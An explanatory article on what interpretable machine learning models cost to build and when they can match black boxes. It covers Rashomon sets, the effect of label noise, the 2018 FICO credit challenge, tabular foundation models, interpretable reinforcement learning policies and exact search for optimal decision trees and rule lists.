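# What it costs to build interpretable models, and when reinforcement learning can have them

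## The question and the concepts it needs

An interpretable machine learning model is one whose designer has restricted its form so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Examples are a short decision tree and a table of points that a doctor adds up at the bedside. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, as large neural networks usually are, or one that its owner keeps secret. The best-known advocate of interpretable models is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), she argued that they should replace black boxes in decisions such as bail and medical treatment, but conceded that they "can entail significant effort to construct", both in computation and in domain expertise.

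The computational cost arises because interpretability works, in practice, as a set of constraints on the model. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of the field's open problems, write the task as a search through a class of permitted models for the one that minimises

average error on the training data + C × penalty for being hard to interpret,

subject to any hard limits that the application imposes. The constant C sets the exchange rate between accuracy and simplicity. If the penalty counts the leaves of a tree and C is 0.01, an extra leaf earns its place only by removing at least one percentage point of training error. Constrained problems are generally harder to solve than unconstrained ones, and for several common kinds of interpretable model the search is provably hard in the worst case.

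Building an interpretable model requires domain experts for two tasks. They must decide what "interpretable" means in their domain, such as at most five questions per patient or a risk that never falls as age rises. They must also help construct the features, the measured quantities from which the model predicts. Rudin acknowledged that when data are clean, complete and free of confounding, fitting a black box is much easier than building an interpretable model. Rudin and colleagues add that people who build interpretable models invariably discover faults in the data, and repairing them delays deployment. They also note that the definition of interpretability may need several rounds of revision with the experts.

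She answered her own concession by arguing that, in high-stakes decisions, analysts' and computers' time costs less than a flawed or overcomplicated model. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 factors, so if people mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all completed forms contain an error. Her argument is about the stakes, and she gave no figures for the effort. It also assumes that the effort produces a good model and that the organisation employs someone who can build one, which she admitted many do not.

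Whether the effort is worthwhile therefore depends on three questions that people often treat as one. Does an accurate, simple model exist for the problem? If so, can an algorithm find it in reasonable time? Who supplies the features it uses?

A dispute about decision trees shows that a good simple model can exist even when an algorithm fails to find it. The statistician Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of the tree-building algorithm CART (1984), later gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) objects that he judged all trees by the ones CART builds. CART is greedy, meaning that it picks the question that looks best at each step and never revises it, so it may miss a better tree. On Monk 2, a standard test dataset, Rudin and colleagues compare a CART tree with 16 leaves, which classifies 69% of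 new cases correctly, with an optimised tree with 9 leaves, which classifies 73% correctly. Rudin is confident that good simple models exist because of the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict about as well as the best one. In an April 2026 keynote reported by the operations research society INFORMS (2026), she argued that when many models perform equally well, accuracy does not require a complex model.

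A simple model also needs meaningful features to be interpretable. A doctor can make sense of a decision tree that tests blood pressure, but nobody can make sense of one the same size that tests the brightness of single pixels. Most of the evidence for simple models comes from tables whose columns are already meaningful quantities, which somebody had to construct.

### Four forms of interpretable model

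Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss an appointment. Each of the following could do the job; the numbers are invented.

- A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions with an output at the end of each path (a leaf). Has the patient missed an appointment in the past year? If not, predict attendance. If so, did they book more than 14 days ahead? Predict a miss if they did and attendance if they did not. This tree has two questions and three leaves. An oblique tree differs in testing weighted sums, for instance whether 3 × missed appointments + 0.1 × days of waiting exceeds 4.
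- A rule list is an ordered list of if-then rules, of which the first that applies decides. If the patient has missed two or more appointments, predict a miss; otherwise, if the patient is under 25 and booked more than 30 days ahead, predict a miss; otherwise predict attendance.
- A scoring system attaches small whole-number points to conditions. A missed appointment in the past year counts 2, booking more than 14 days ahead counts 1, and being under 25 counts 1. The clinic telephones everyone with 3 points or more. A 22-year-old with one missed appointment who booked yesterday has 3 points and gets a call.
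- An additive model sums one curve per feature. The curve for age might stand at 0.8 for a 20-year-old and sink to 0 by age 45, and the curve for waiting time might climb from 0 at one week to 1.2 at two months and then level off. With a baseline of −1.5, a 20-year-old who has waited two months gets −1.5 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 0.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), converts this to a risk of 62%.

The forms overlap. A rule list is a tree that branches on one side only, and a scoring system is an additive model whose curves move in whole-number steps. Trees and rule lists easily express combinations of conditions, such as a long wait that matters only for people who have missed appointments before, whereas a scoring system adds the same points for a given feature whatever else is true of the patient. An additive model works best for continuous quantities whose effect is nonlinear.

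None of these needs a post-hoc explanation, a separate account of what a black box appears to do. Rudin objects that such an account cannot be perfectly faithful, because if it were, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and nobody can be sure when. Even when two models produce the same outputs, they may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin answers that race correlates with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race beyond those correlations. Whether a model is an explanation depends on which model makes the decisions. A small tree fitted to copy a neural network is an explanation while the network makes them,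 but if the tree replaces the network, it is an interpretable model and should be judged on its own accuracy.

### Why size is only a proxy for understanding

Researchers usually measure interpretability by sparsity, meaning how few leaves, rules or features a model has. A computer can count and minimise these, which it cannot do with human comprehension. Size does affect how easily people can inspect a model. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) start from an equation for loan default that multiplies 42 features, each raised to its own fitted power. The equation is fully visible but cumbersome to inspect. They shorten it to a rule over seven features that keeps only the direction of each effect. People who assessed such simplified forms found them more readable, but the form they preferred varied with their profession.

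Simulatability is a more exact idea. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model transparent in this sense if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in reasonable time. He notes that this might refer to the whole model or to the work behind one prediction. As a tree gets deeper, its total size can quickly outgrow the work each prediction takes. A full tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions and 1,024 leaves, but each prediction needs only ten answers. A nurse could easily use that tree even though no regulator could understand it as a whole. Lipton concludes that no class of model is interpretable by nature, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

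Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had 3,800 people estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight and whether people could see its coefficients. For ordinary apartments, the model's predictions were the same in all four conditions. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict, as simulatability would suggest. But people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients.

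Easier simulation did not lead to better decisions. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. When the researchers added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, the gap nearly disappeared, which suggests that seeing the coefficients had overloaded people's attention. The participants were lay people recruited online, and a trained valuer might have noticed the bathrooms without the note.

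Models with the same number of rules can also differ in how hard they are to understand. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) timed people as they worked through sets of logical rules. People took around 20 seconds longer when the rules introduced new intermediate concepts, which they had to hold in mind while applying the rules. They took around 10 seconds longer when the rule set was longer, and at most a few seconds longer when the same terms appeared in more rules. The analysis excluded more than half of the 900 recruits because they failed the practice questions, so the times come from people who already handled logic fairly well. A leaf count is so a convenient target for an algorithm, but only indirect evidence that anyone will understand the result. Rudin and colleagues themselves warn that more sparsity does not always mean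 more interpretability, and suggest that a lender might prefer several small models, one for credit history and another for past defaults, to a single very short one.

### From single predictions to sequences of actions

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts repeatedly and learns from the rewards that follow. Rudin and colleagues use the control of type 1 diabetes as an example. The state is the information about the patient at a given moment, such as glucose readings, diet, exercise and weight. The action is a dose of insulin. The reward is positive when blood sugar is in the healthy range and negative otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives an action for every state, and is the part a person would want to read.

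The usual formal description is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. The agent tries to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted:

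r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

In an invented example with γ = 0.9, a patient's blood sugar is too high. A large dose brings it into range at the first reading but makes it too low at the next two. The rewards are 1, −1 and −1, so the return is 1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −0.71. A smaller dose leaves the first reading too high but brings the next two into range, for a return of −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71. Choosing by the first reading alone would favor the large dose, even though its return is lower.

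A policy can take any of the forms described above, with actions in place of predictions. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Their plot of its choices against the pole's angle and speed immediately shows that the policy treats left and right differently, which would be hard to spot in a neural network's weights. The warning about size applies here too. Ringer and Tokic (2026) observe in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that trees extracted from trained networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably, even though every step is explicit.

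A good small model is harder to find when decisions come in sequence. In ordinary prediction, the data are available from the start, and a wrong answer for one patient doesn't change the next patient's case. A reinforcement learning agent has to collect its data by exploring, and its actions determine which states it reaches. The reward for a good choice may arrive many steps later, so it is hard to tell which action earned it. These difficulties are particularly serious for a small tree, because each leaf prescribes one action for many states. Changing the action at one leaf changes how often the agent reaches the other leaves and which actions are best there, so the actions for all the leaves have to be chosen together.

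In 2021, Rudin and colleagues left three questions open, including which constraints on a policy would make it both interpretable and accurate. Trees and logical rules work well when the state already consists of statements such as "block 1 is on block 2", but in many tasks the state consists only of camera images or raw sensor readings.

They also asked under what assumptions an interpretable policy exists that performs as well as a black box, and they wanted a simple test that would show whether a good interpretable policy exists before anyone spends effort searching for it. An earlier system whose policies were short, readable programs had performed slightly worse than the neural networks it imitated. That result didn't show whether imitation was a poor way to find a readable policy or whether no good short policy existed.

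Their remaining question was whether the state can be simplified or made understandable. They cite medical work that computed a policy only for the moments when clinicians treat patients differently, instead of for every time step. This left far fewer states to plan for, and a doctor would recognise a choice in each of them.

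## Why an accurate simple model often exists

Breiman (2001) did much to spread the belief that accurate models have to be complicated. He called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, and his evidence was random forests, a method he invented that grows 50 or 100 trees with some randomness in their construction and combines their predictions by vote. Forests had lower error rates than single CART trees on all ten datasets he tested, including breast cancer cases (2.9% against 5.9%), letters of the alphabet (3.4% against 12.4%) and handwritten digits (6.2% against 17.1%). Nobody can follow a vote among 100 trees, so he gave forests an F for interpretability. He advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

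In the same essay, Breiman observed that many quite different models often predict about equally well, which Rudin uses to argue against him. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one crime. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five for a linear regression, and usually many of these regressions come within 1% of the lowest error. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a very different decision tree with almost the same test error. He took this as a warning to statisticians who draw conclusions about how nature works from a single fitted model.

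In her 2025 reply to Breiman, Rudin argues that accuracy and simplicity do not generally conflict when many good models exist, because some of those models are likely to be simple. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because the only simple models he considered, apart from CART's trees, were linear. In a linear model, the risk of reoffending has to change at a constant rate with age, but the actual risk falls and then levels off. An additive model can represent that curve and still fit on a sheet of paper.

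Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had told Breiman much the same in a published comment. All his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data, and his additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm.

Breiman's own results suggest that how much less accurate a single tree is than a forest depends on the problem. On the diabetes data, where even the forest was wrong 24.2% of the time, the tree came within about one percentage point of it. On letters and digits, where near-perfect prediction is possible, the tree was at least nine points worse. The glass data do not fit this pattern, since the forest's error was 22.0% and the tree's 30.4%, but that dataset has only 214 cases across six classes.

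### Counting the good models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, gave Breiman's remark a precise form. Let F be a class of models, for instance all decision trees of depth seven. Let L̂(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data, and let f̂ be a model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is then

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

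The analyst chooses the margin θ. If the best tree misclassifies 20% of the training cases and θ is 0.05, every tree that misclassifies at most 25% belongs to the set.

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F, which is the chance that a model picked at random from F is a good one. For a finite class, size means the number of models, so if 30 out of 1,000 possible trees fall within the margin, the ratio is 3%. For a class with continuous coefficients, size means volume.

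Both quantities depend on which models the analyst includes in F. If the analyst adds a model that beats all the others, the lowest loss falls, and models that used to be within the margin may drop out of the set.

### From many good models to a simple one

The existence argument concerns a complex class of models, such as all linear models, and a simple class contained in it, such as all short scoring systems. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) explains the argument in terms of balls. A ball is the set of all models within some distance δ of a central model, where distance could be the share of cases on which two models disagree.

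1. Suppose the Rashomon set of the complex class is large. Then several balls fit inside it without overlapping.
2. Suppose also that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ. Then each ball contains a simple model.
3. Each ball lies entirely inside the Rashomon set, so these simple models are also good.
4. The balls do not overlap, so the simple models are all different. If four balls fit, there are at least four accurate simple models.

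The argument fails if the Rashomon set is too thin to contain a ball, because the simple model nearest to a good one may then lie just outside the set. It also fails if the simple models are all clustered in one part of the complex class, because the good models may be in another.

The argument also assumes that the loss changes smoothly. Semenova and her co-authors require it to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that the losses of two models at distance δ differ by at most K × δ. Without this condition, a simple model could be very close to a good model and still perform badly. If distance is the share of cases on which two classifiers disagree, the error rate satisfies the condition with K = 1. For example, two classifiers that disagree on 2% of cases differ in error by at most two percentage points.

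The argument depends mainly on the assumption that every good model has a simple model close to it. If that holds, the best model has one too. Suppose a small tree agrees with the best forest on 98% of the cases. Its error is then at most two points higher, however many other good models there are. A large Rashomon set increases the number of accurate simple models, but the assumption alone guarantees at least one. However, the argument was meant to show that simple models can perform about as well as good complex ones, and the assumption almost takes that for granted.

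The number of good models matters more if the simple models are scattered through the complex class. Semenova and colleagues study this case by treating the simple class as a random sample of the complex one. If the complex class has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, a sample of 526 is enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability. The chance that none of the 526 is good is about 0.99^526, or half a percent. If only 0.1% are good, the sample has to contain 5,156 models. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, since nobody chooses a simple class at random. The proportions of good models they measured on real data were also far smaller. For trees of depth seven, 10^−37 percent counted as large, and a random sample would need more than 10^39 models to have a good chance of including a good one. In practice, then, the argument depends on closeness.

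Rudin and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that simple models can come close to complex ones on tabular data. Shallow trees approximate deeper ones, especially if the analyst has kept the deeper ones from overfitting. Any boosted ensemble, which adds up many small trees, is equivalent to one deeper tree, but that tree may be much too large to read, and general approximation results don't guarantee a small one. Semenova and her co-authors include a result for models that are constant on each cell of a fixed grid. With d features and N cells, the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving the error with ten features therefore takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many cells. A small tree can come close only if a few features or combinations of features carry most of the information, which has to be tested empirically.

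Some problems also have no good small model. Rudin and colleagues point out that Rashomon sets can be extremely small when a complicated function generates the labels without noise. Suppose each case consists of 20 switches, every combination is equally common, and the label is "yes" if an odd number of switches are on. A tree that leaves any switch untested does no better than chance. An accurate tree needs a leaf for each of the 2^20 combinations, which is more than a million. But if someone adds a feature that records whether an odd number of switches are on, the tree needs to test only that feature. So whether a simple model exists depends on the features as well as the problem.

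For the same reason, Rudin and colleagues accept that there is generally a trade-off when a simple model has to copy a black box that someone has already chosen. The black box is a fixed function without noise, and the copy has to reproduce its quirks, including those unrelated to the real outcomes, which a simple model trained on the outcomes themselves can ignore.

### Why noise helps simple models

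*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers a four-step explanation of why so many models are about equally good. Noise here means randomness in the outcomes. For example, two people may leave prison with identical records, and only one of them reoffends, perhaps because the other found a job.

First, noise makes a model's loss more variable. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases, its loss is 1 on those cases and 0 on the others, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Flipping 20% of the labels at random raises the model's error to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the variance to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19.

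Greater variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new cases. The researchers prove a bound whose main term grows with the square root of the variance divided by the number of cases. In the example, that term rises by nearly half.

Analysts notice the problem when they test their models on held-out data, and respond by choosing a simpler class of models. Researchers simulated this on four datasets by adding label noise and using cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out portions of the data) to choose the depth of a CART tree. As they added more noise, cross-validation chose shallower trees.

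Finally, a larger share of the models in a simpler class are good, because the number of bad models grows faster than the number of good ones as a class grows. The researchers found this pattern on 19 datasets, using trees of depth one to seven and linear models with one to four features. They also proved it for trees under certain conditions. One is that every leaf of a good tree correctly classifies a clear majority of its cases. When many models in the simpler class are good, an even simpler class may contain a good one, by the argument about balls.

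If a share ρ of the labels is flipped at random, a model with error e ends up with error e + ρ(1 − 2e). The difference in error between any two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. With 20% of the labels flipped, a five-point lead becomes a three-point lead, so more models fall within any fixed margin of the best. In an experiment on 12 datasets, the researchers flipped up to 25% of the labels and counted all the good sparse trees of depth four. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments of this kind, and that they mainly studied loss measured by counting errors.

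The explanation also depends on the amount of data. Analysts switch to simpler models because their complex ones overfit, and overfitting becomes less of a problem as the number of cases grows. A bank with a hundred million loans can use a more complicated model than a hospital with 500 patients, even if the outcomes are equally noisy.

Rudin divides machine learning problems into noisy and noise-free ones. The same input can lead to different outcomes in a noisy problem, such as predicting a loan default, but it determines the answer in a noise-free one, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. She counts computer vision and language as noise-free, and says that this is why complex neural networks dominate there. She writes that they "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems, and that they cannot. Simple methods also do well on some noise-free problems. Rudin and her colleagues mention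 MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which nearly every method succeeds because the classes lie far apart.

Many good models can exist without a simple one among them, however. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes a study in which D'Amour and his colleagues trained image, language and medical models several times, usually changing only the random starting weights. The networks scored almost the same on ordinary tests. On stress tests, such as recognising pixelated images, they differed much more, sometimes by an order of magnitude. The Rashomon effect is therefore strong in fields where Rudin expects less of it. Yet these fields lack a class of readable models that performs nearly as well as the networks when the input consists of pixels.

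Language doesn't fit the division well either. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so predicting the next word is a noisy problem by Rudin's definition, yet large neural networks dominate it. Noise seems to help simple models only when the features are already meaningful. Rudin included that condition in her 2018 essay, where she wrote that simple and complex models often show no significant difference in performance on structured data with meaningful features, after preprocessing.

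### Fifty-two datasets and a cheap test

Semenova, Rudin and Parr tested their ideas on 52 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use to compare algorithms. The task was classification in 38 of them and predicting a number in the other 14. On the classification datasets, they ran five standard methods: logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines (which can draw smooth, curved boundaries between classes). Nobody can list all the models these methods might produce, so they used trees of depth seven as a stand-in. They sampled 250,000 trees for each split of the data and estimated what share of all such trees came within five percentage points of the lowest training error that any of the five methods reached.

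Where the Rashomon ratio was large, the five methods performed within about five points of each other, and their accuracy on new cases was close to their accuracy on the training data. The researchers found no dataset with a large ratio on which the methods differed widely.

They then varied the size of the class, from trees of depth one to trees of depth seven. For the regression datasets, they used polynomials of degree one to eight, built on three summary features. At first, larger classes lowered the training error while the Rashomon ratio stayed level or rose. Beyond a certain size, the error hardly improved and the ratio fell steeply. Plotted against each other, the error and the ratio form a curve shaped like the Greek letter Γ, which the researchers call the Rashomon curve. It appeared on all 52 datasets, at least in part. Very easy datasets showed only the steep fall, because the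 smallest trees were already accurate.

The fall in the ratio is not very surprising, since the number of possible trees grows very quickly with depth. The levelling-off of the error is more informative, because it means that small trees reached most of the attainable accuracy on these datasets. The corner of the curve, or elbow, is the simplest class of trees with a low error. It was at depth four for one of the Monk's datasets, at depth three for a dataset on recognising skin in images, and at a single question for a version of the Nursery dataset. On new cases, trees from the elbow did at least as well as trees from larger classes.

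Computing a whole curve is usually impractical, so Semenova and colleagues suggest instead running several standard methods before starting a computationally demanding search for an interpretable model. If the methods perform alike and do well on new data, an accurate simple model is likely to exist and the search is worthwhile. If they perform differently, the problem may need a richer class of models or a specialised method, as image recognition does.

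The test is useful but not conclusive. The study found that methods perform similarly when the Rashomon ratio is large, but an analyst who uses the test infers a large ratio from similar performance. On some datasets, the methods performed similarly even though the measured ratio was small. The researchers suspect this was partly a measurement problem, since strongly correlated features make the ratio look smaller than it is. The methods may also perform similarly because they have all found essentially the same model. To rule this out, the researchers recommend checking whether the models disagree on individual cases.

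An analyst might reach the same conclusion without the theory. Logistic regression and CART are fairly simple methods. If they perform about as well as forests and boosted trees, the analyst already has a fairly simple accurate model, and the open question is whether a smaller one would do. Five points is also a generous definition of similar performance, since a lender or a hospital might care about a loss of two.

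### The 2018 credit challenge

The best-known demonstration is the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, a credit-scoring competition that FICO held in 2018 with Google and several universities. FICO supplied 23 features about people's credit histories, and the task was to predict who would default on a loan. According to *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the Inclusive Design Research Centre's summary of an article by Rudin and Joanna Radin, entrants were supposed to build a complicated black box and explain how it worked. One team broke the rules by submitting a fully interpretable model.

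That team, from Duke University, chose an additive model. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) explains that additive models, unlike rules, suit data with many continuous features. They can also easily satisfy FICO's requirement that predicted risk only rise, or only fall, as certain features increase. The model's first layer computed small scores for groups of related features, such as past delinquencies, and its second layer combined them into an overall risk.

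Rudin and colleagues (2024) compare this model with standard methods on ten test portions of the data. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| 8-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% | 0.799 |
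| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

Each model's accuracy varied by about two points between test portions, so the additive model's lead is good evidence that it is no worse, but not firm evidence that it is better. Two smaller models, a tree with seven leaves and an additive model that used only 11 of the features, came close at about 72%.

The models also relied on different information, as one would expect from the Rashomon effect. When the researchers scrambled the feature ExternalRiskEstimate, the loss of the boosted trees rose by 18% and that of the two-layer model by only 1%. Logistic regression depended most on the share of their available credit that people were using, and the two-layer model on the number of recent credit inquiries.

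FICO drew a different lesson. In its announcement of the winners, who came from IBM, Duke and New York University, the company's vice president Jari Koister said they had shown that "complex machine learning algorithms can also be explainable". FICO had judged entries by how useful their explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and by how long the explanations took to read. The accuracy figures, however, suggest that this dataset did not need a complex algorithm.

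The dataset suited simple models, though. Ordinary logistic regression outperformed every black box in the table, so there was apparently little complicated structure to find. The features also came from earlier work on credit, and one of them, judging by its name, is itself an estimate of risk. Rudin and colleagues, however, see the data as a hard test because the applicants seem to come from an unusually risky group, in which defaulters are difficult to tell apart from the rest.

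Results from other noisy domains also suggest that accurate simple models often exist. In her 2018 essay, Rudin reports that a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest in Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, without a learning algorithm to tune it for accuracy. She also cites more persuasive studies, in which standard and interpretable learning methods performed about equally well on many versions of the reoffending problem. In her own work on electrical failures in New York, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset.

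### How much more accurate the newest black boxes are

Most of this evidence compares simple models with forests, boosted trees and ordinary neural networks. Researchers have since developed pretrained models for tables, of which TabPFN is the best known. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It receives the labelled cases of a new table as part of its input and predicts the remaining cases at once, without being trained on that table. Its developers wrote in *Nature* in 2025 that it outperformed all previous methods by a wide margin on datasets with up to 10,000 cases.

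Later comparisons found that pretrained models had a moderate but fairly consistent advantage over boosted trees. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN had an average score of 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees (a difference of 0.026, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.010 to 0.047). *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage at two to four percentage points of accuracy. It also reports that TabPFN's probabilities were more trustworthy, differing from the observed frequencies by less than 0.05 on average, while the error for tree ensembles often exceeded 0.08.

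In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the newer TabPFN-3, a neural network, had a higher AUC than CatBoost, the strongest conventional method, on 13 of 14 datasets about loan defaults. It also did better on six of seven datasets about how much money lenders lose when a borrower defaults. Results this consistent are unlikely to be luck, so boosted trees such as CatBoost had evidently not reached the limit that noise sets. This counts against Rudin's statement that neural networks cannot improve on other methods for noisy problems, among which she includes credit risk.

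These studies compare one black box with another, so they do not directly measure how far interpretable models lag behind. As a rough estimate, a good additive model that matches boosted trees on a table would typically be two to four points less accurate than a pretrained model. The gap would be larger where the additive model already trails boosted trees, and there might be hardly any gap on data like FICO's, where the additive model was slightly ahead. A direct comparison of pretrained models with carefully optimised small trees and additive models would measure the gap.

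A gap of two to four points is also within the five-point margin that Semenova, Rudin and Parr used to define a good model. By that standard, a simple model that matches boosted trees would usually still belong to the Rashomon set after TabPFN, but with a one-point margin it often would not. Whether an "equally accurate" simple model exists therefore depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to give up, which depends on how much the lost accuracy matters in the application. Rudin would add that a small deficit on a fixed dataset may disappear once people can read the model and correct the data.

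An accurate simple model may exist even when the simple model that was fitted is less accurate than a complex one. *TabPFN* (2025) compared the TabPFN model with LASSO, a standard method for fitting linear models that use few features. Even when LASSO's assumptions about the data were correct, TabPFN sometimes predicted better. In those cases an accurate simple model existed by construction, but LASSO did not estimate it well enough from the available data. The theory of Rashomon sets implies that good simple models are likely to exist, but it does not identify them. An algorithm still has to find them, and that search can be very hard.

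## Searching exactly for the best small model

To search for the best small model, an algorithm needs a single number by which to compare candidates. For trees and rule lists, researchers usually minimise

misclassification rate + λ × size.

This is the general formula given earlier, with the share of misclassified training cases as the error, the number of leaves or rules as the penalty, and λ in place of C.

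Suppose a tree with three leaves misclassifies 20% of the training cases and a tree with eight leaves misclassifies 17%. At λ = 0.01, the small tree scores 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23 and the large one 0.17 + 0.08 = 0.25, so the small tree is better. At λ = 0.005, the scores are 0.215 and 0.21, so the large tree is better. They tie at λ = 0.006, where the penalty for five extra leaves equals the reduction in error of three percentage points.

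The analyst has to choose λ, either by deciding how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model or by testing several values on held-out data. "The best model" therefore means the one with the lowest score on the training data for a given λ, form of model and list of permitted questions.

### Why greedy learning can miss the best tree

Greedy learning can fail badly even on a simple problem. Suppose there are three yes-or-no features, A, B and C. A and B are independent coin tosses, and the label is "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes" (exclusive or). C is a noisy copy of the label that agrees with it 60% of the time, whatever the values of A and B.

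A greedy algorithm that builds a tree with at most two tests per case starts by trying each feature alone. Splitting on A doesn't reduce the error, because half the cases have the label "yes" whatever the value of A, and the same is true of B. Splitting on C reduces the error from 50% to 40%, so the algorithm puts C at the top of the tree. It can then split each side once more, but neither A nor B alone reduces the error there, so it stays at 40%. The best tree of the same depth tests A and then B, and classifies every case correctly. The greedy algorithm misses this tree because splitting on A doesn't reduce the error until a split on B follows.

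Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, prove that for every depth limit there are data on which a greedy tree does hardly better than a coin toss, while one built by looking further ahead is almost perfect. Such data are artificial, but on real datasets the average gap between greedy and optimal trees is only one or two percentage points.

### How a search can avoid listing every tree

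An algorithm cannot simply try every tree. With 50 yes-or-no features, a full tree of depth three has seven questions, which allows 50^7 trees, or about 780 billion. A full tree of depth five has 31 questions, which allows about 5 × 10^52. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the best tree of limited size is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every dataset. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a particular dataset may be much easier.

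The fastest exact algorithms rely on two ideas. One is dynamic programming, which means storing the solutions of subproblems for reuse. At any point in a tree, the best way to continue depends only on which cases have reached that point and how many levels remain. In the clinic example, the patients who have missed an appointment and booked more than 14 days ahead are the same group whichever question came first, so the algorithm needs to find the best subtree for them only once. It can also optimise the left and right sides of a split separately. (The leaves of a policy are not independent in this way.) With 50 features and a depth of five, there are at most about (2 × 50)^5, or ten billion, subproblems to solve, far fewer than the 10^52 possible trees.

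The other idea is branch and bound. For each group of cases, the algorithm keeps an upper bound, the score of some known subtree, and a lower bound, a score that no subtree can beat. These bounds let it rule out large numbers of trees without examining them. Suppose λ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 training cases. If a leaf misclassifies ten cases, another question could reduce the error by at most 0.01, but the extra leaf would add a penalty of 0.01, so the algorithm can stop there without trying any question.

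The algorithm also uses bounds to compare questions. Suppose that after a question about age, the lower bounds of the two sides add up to 0.25, and that after a question about waiting time, the upper bounds add up to 0.22. Age can't be the best question at that point, so the algorithm discards every tree that uses it there. When the upper and lower bounds for the whole dataset meet, the algorithm has found the best tree and a proof that no other tree is better, called a certificate of optimality.

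### Rule lists and the COMPAS comparison

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) applied branch and bound to rule lists. Its algorithm, CORELS, starts from a set of candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20", and builds lists from the top by adding one condition at a time. Each rule predicts the more common label among the cases it captures.

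The main bound works because later rules in a list cannot correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.35, λ is 0.005, and the first two rules of a new list already misclassify 34.5% of all cases. Any list that starts with these two rules scores at least 0.345 + 0.01 = 0.355, so CORELS discards every such list. With 122 candidate conditions, that removes about 1.7 million lists of up to five rules in one step.

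Several other bounds reduce the search further:

- Each new rule costs λ, so CORELS stops extending a list if its lower bound plus λ already reaches the best score.
- Every rule in an optimal list must classify at least a share λ of the cases correctly. Otherwise, removing the rule would improve the score.
- If several people have identical features but different outcomes, any model must be wrong about some of them. CORELS counts these unavoidable errors in advance and adds them to the lower bound.
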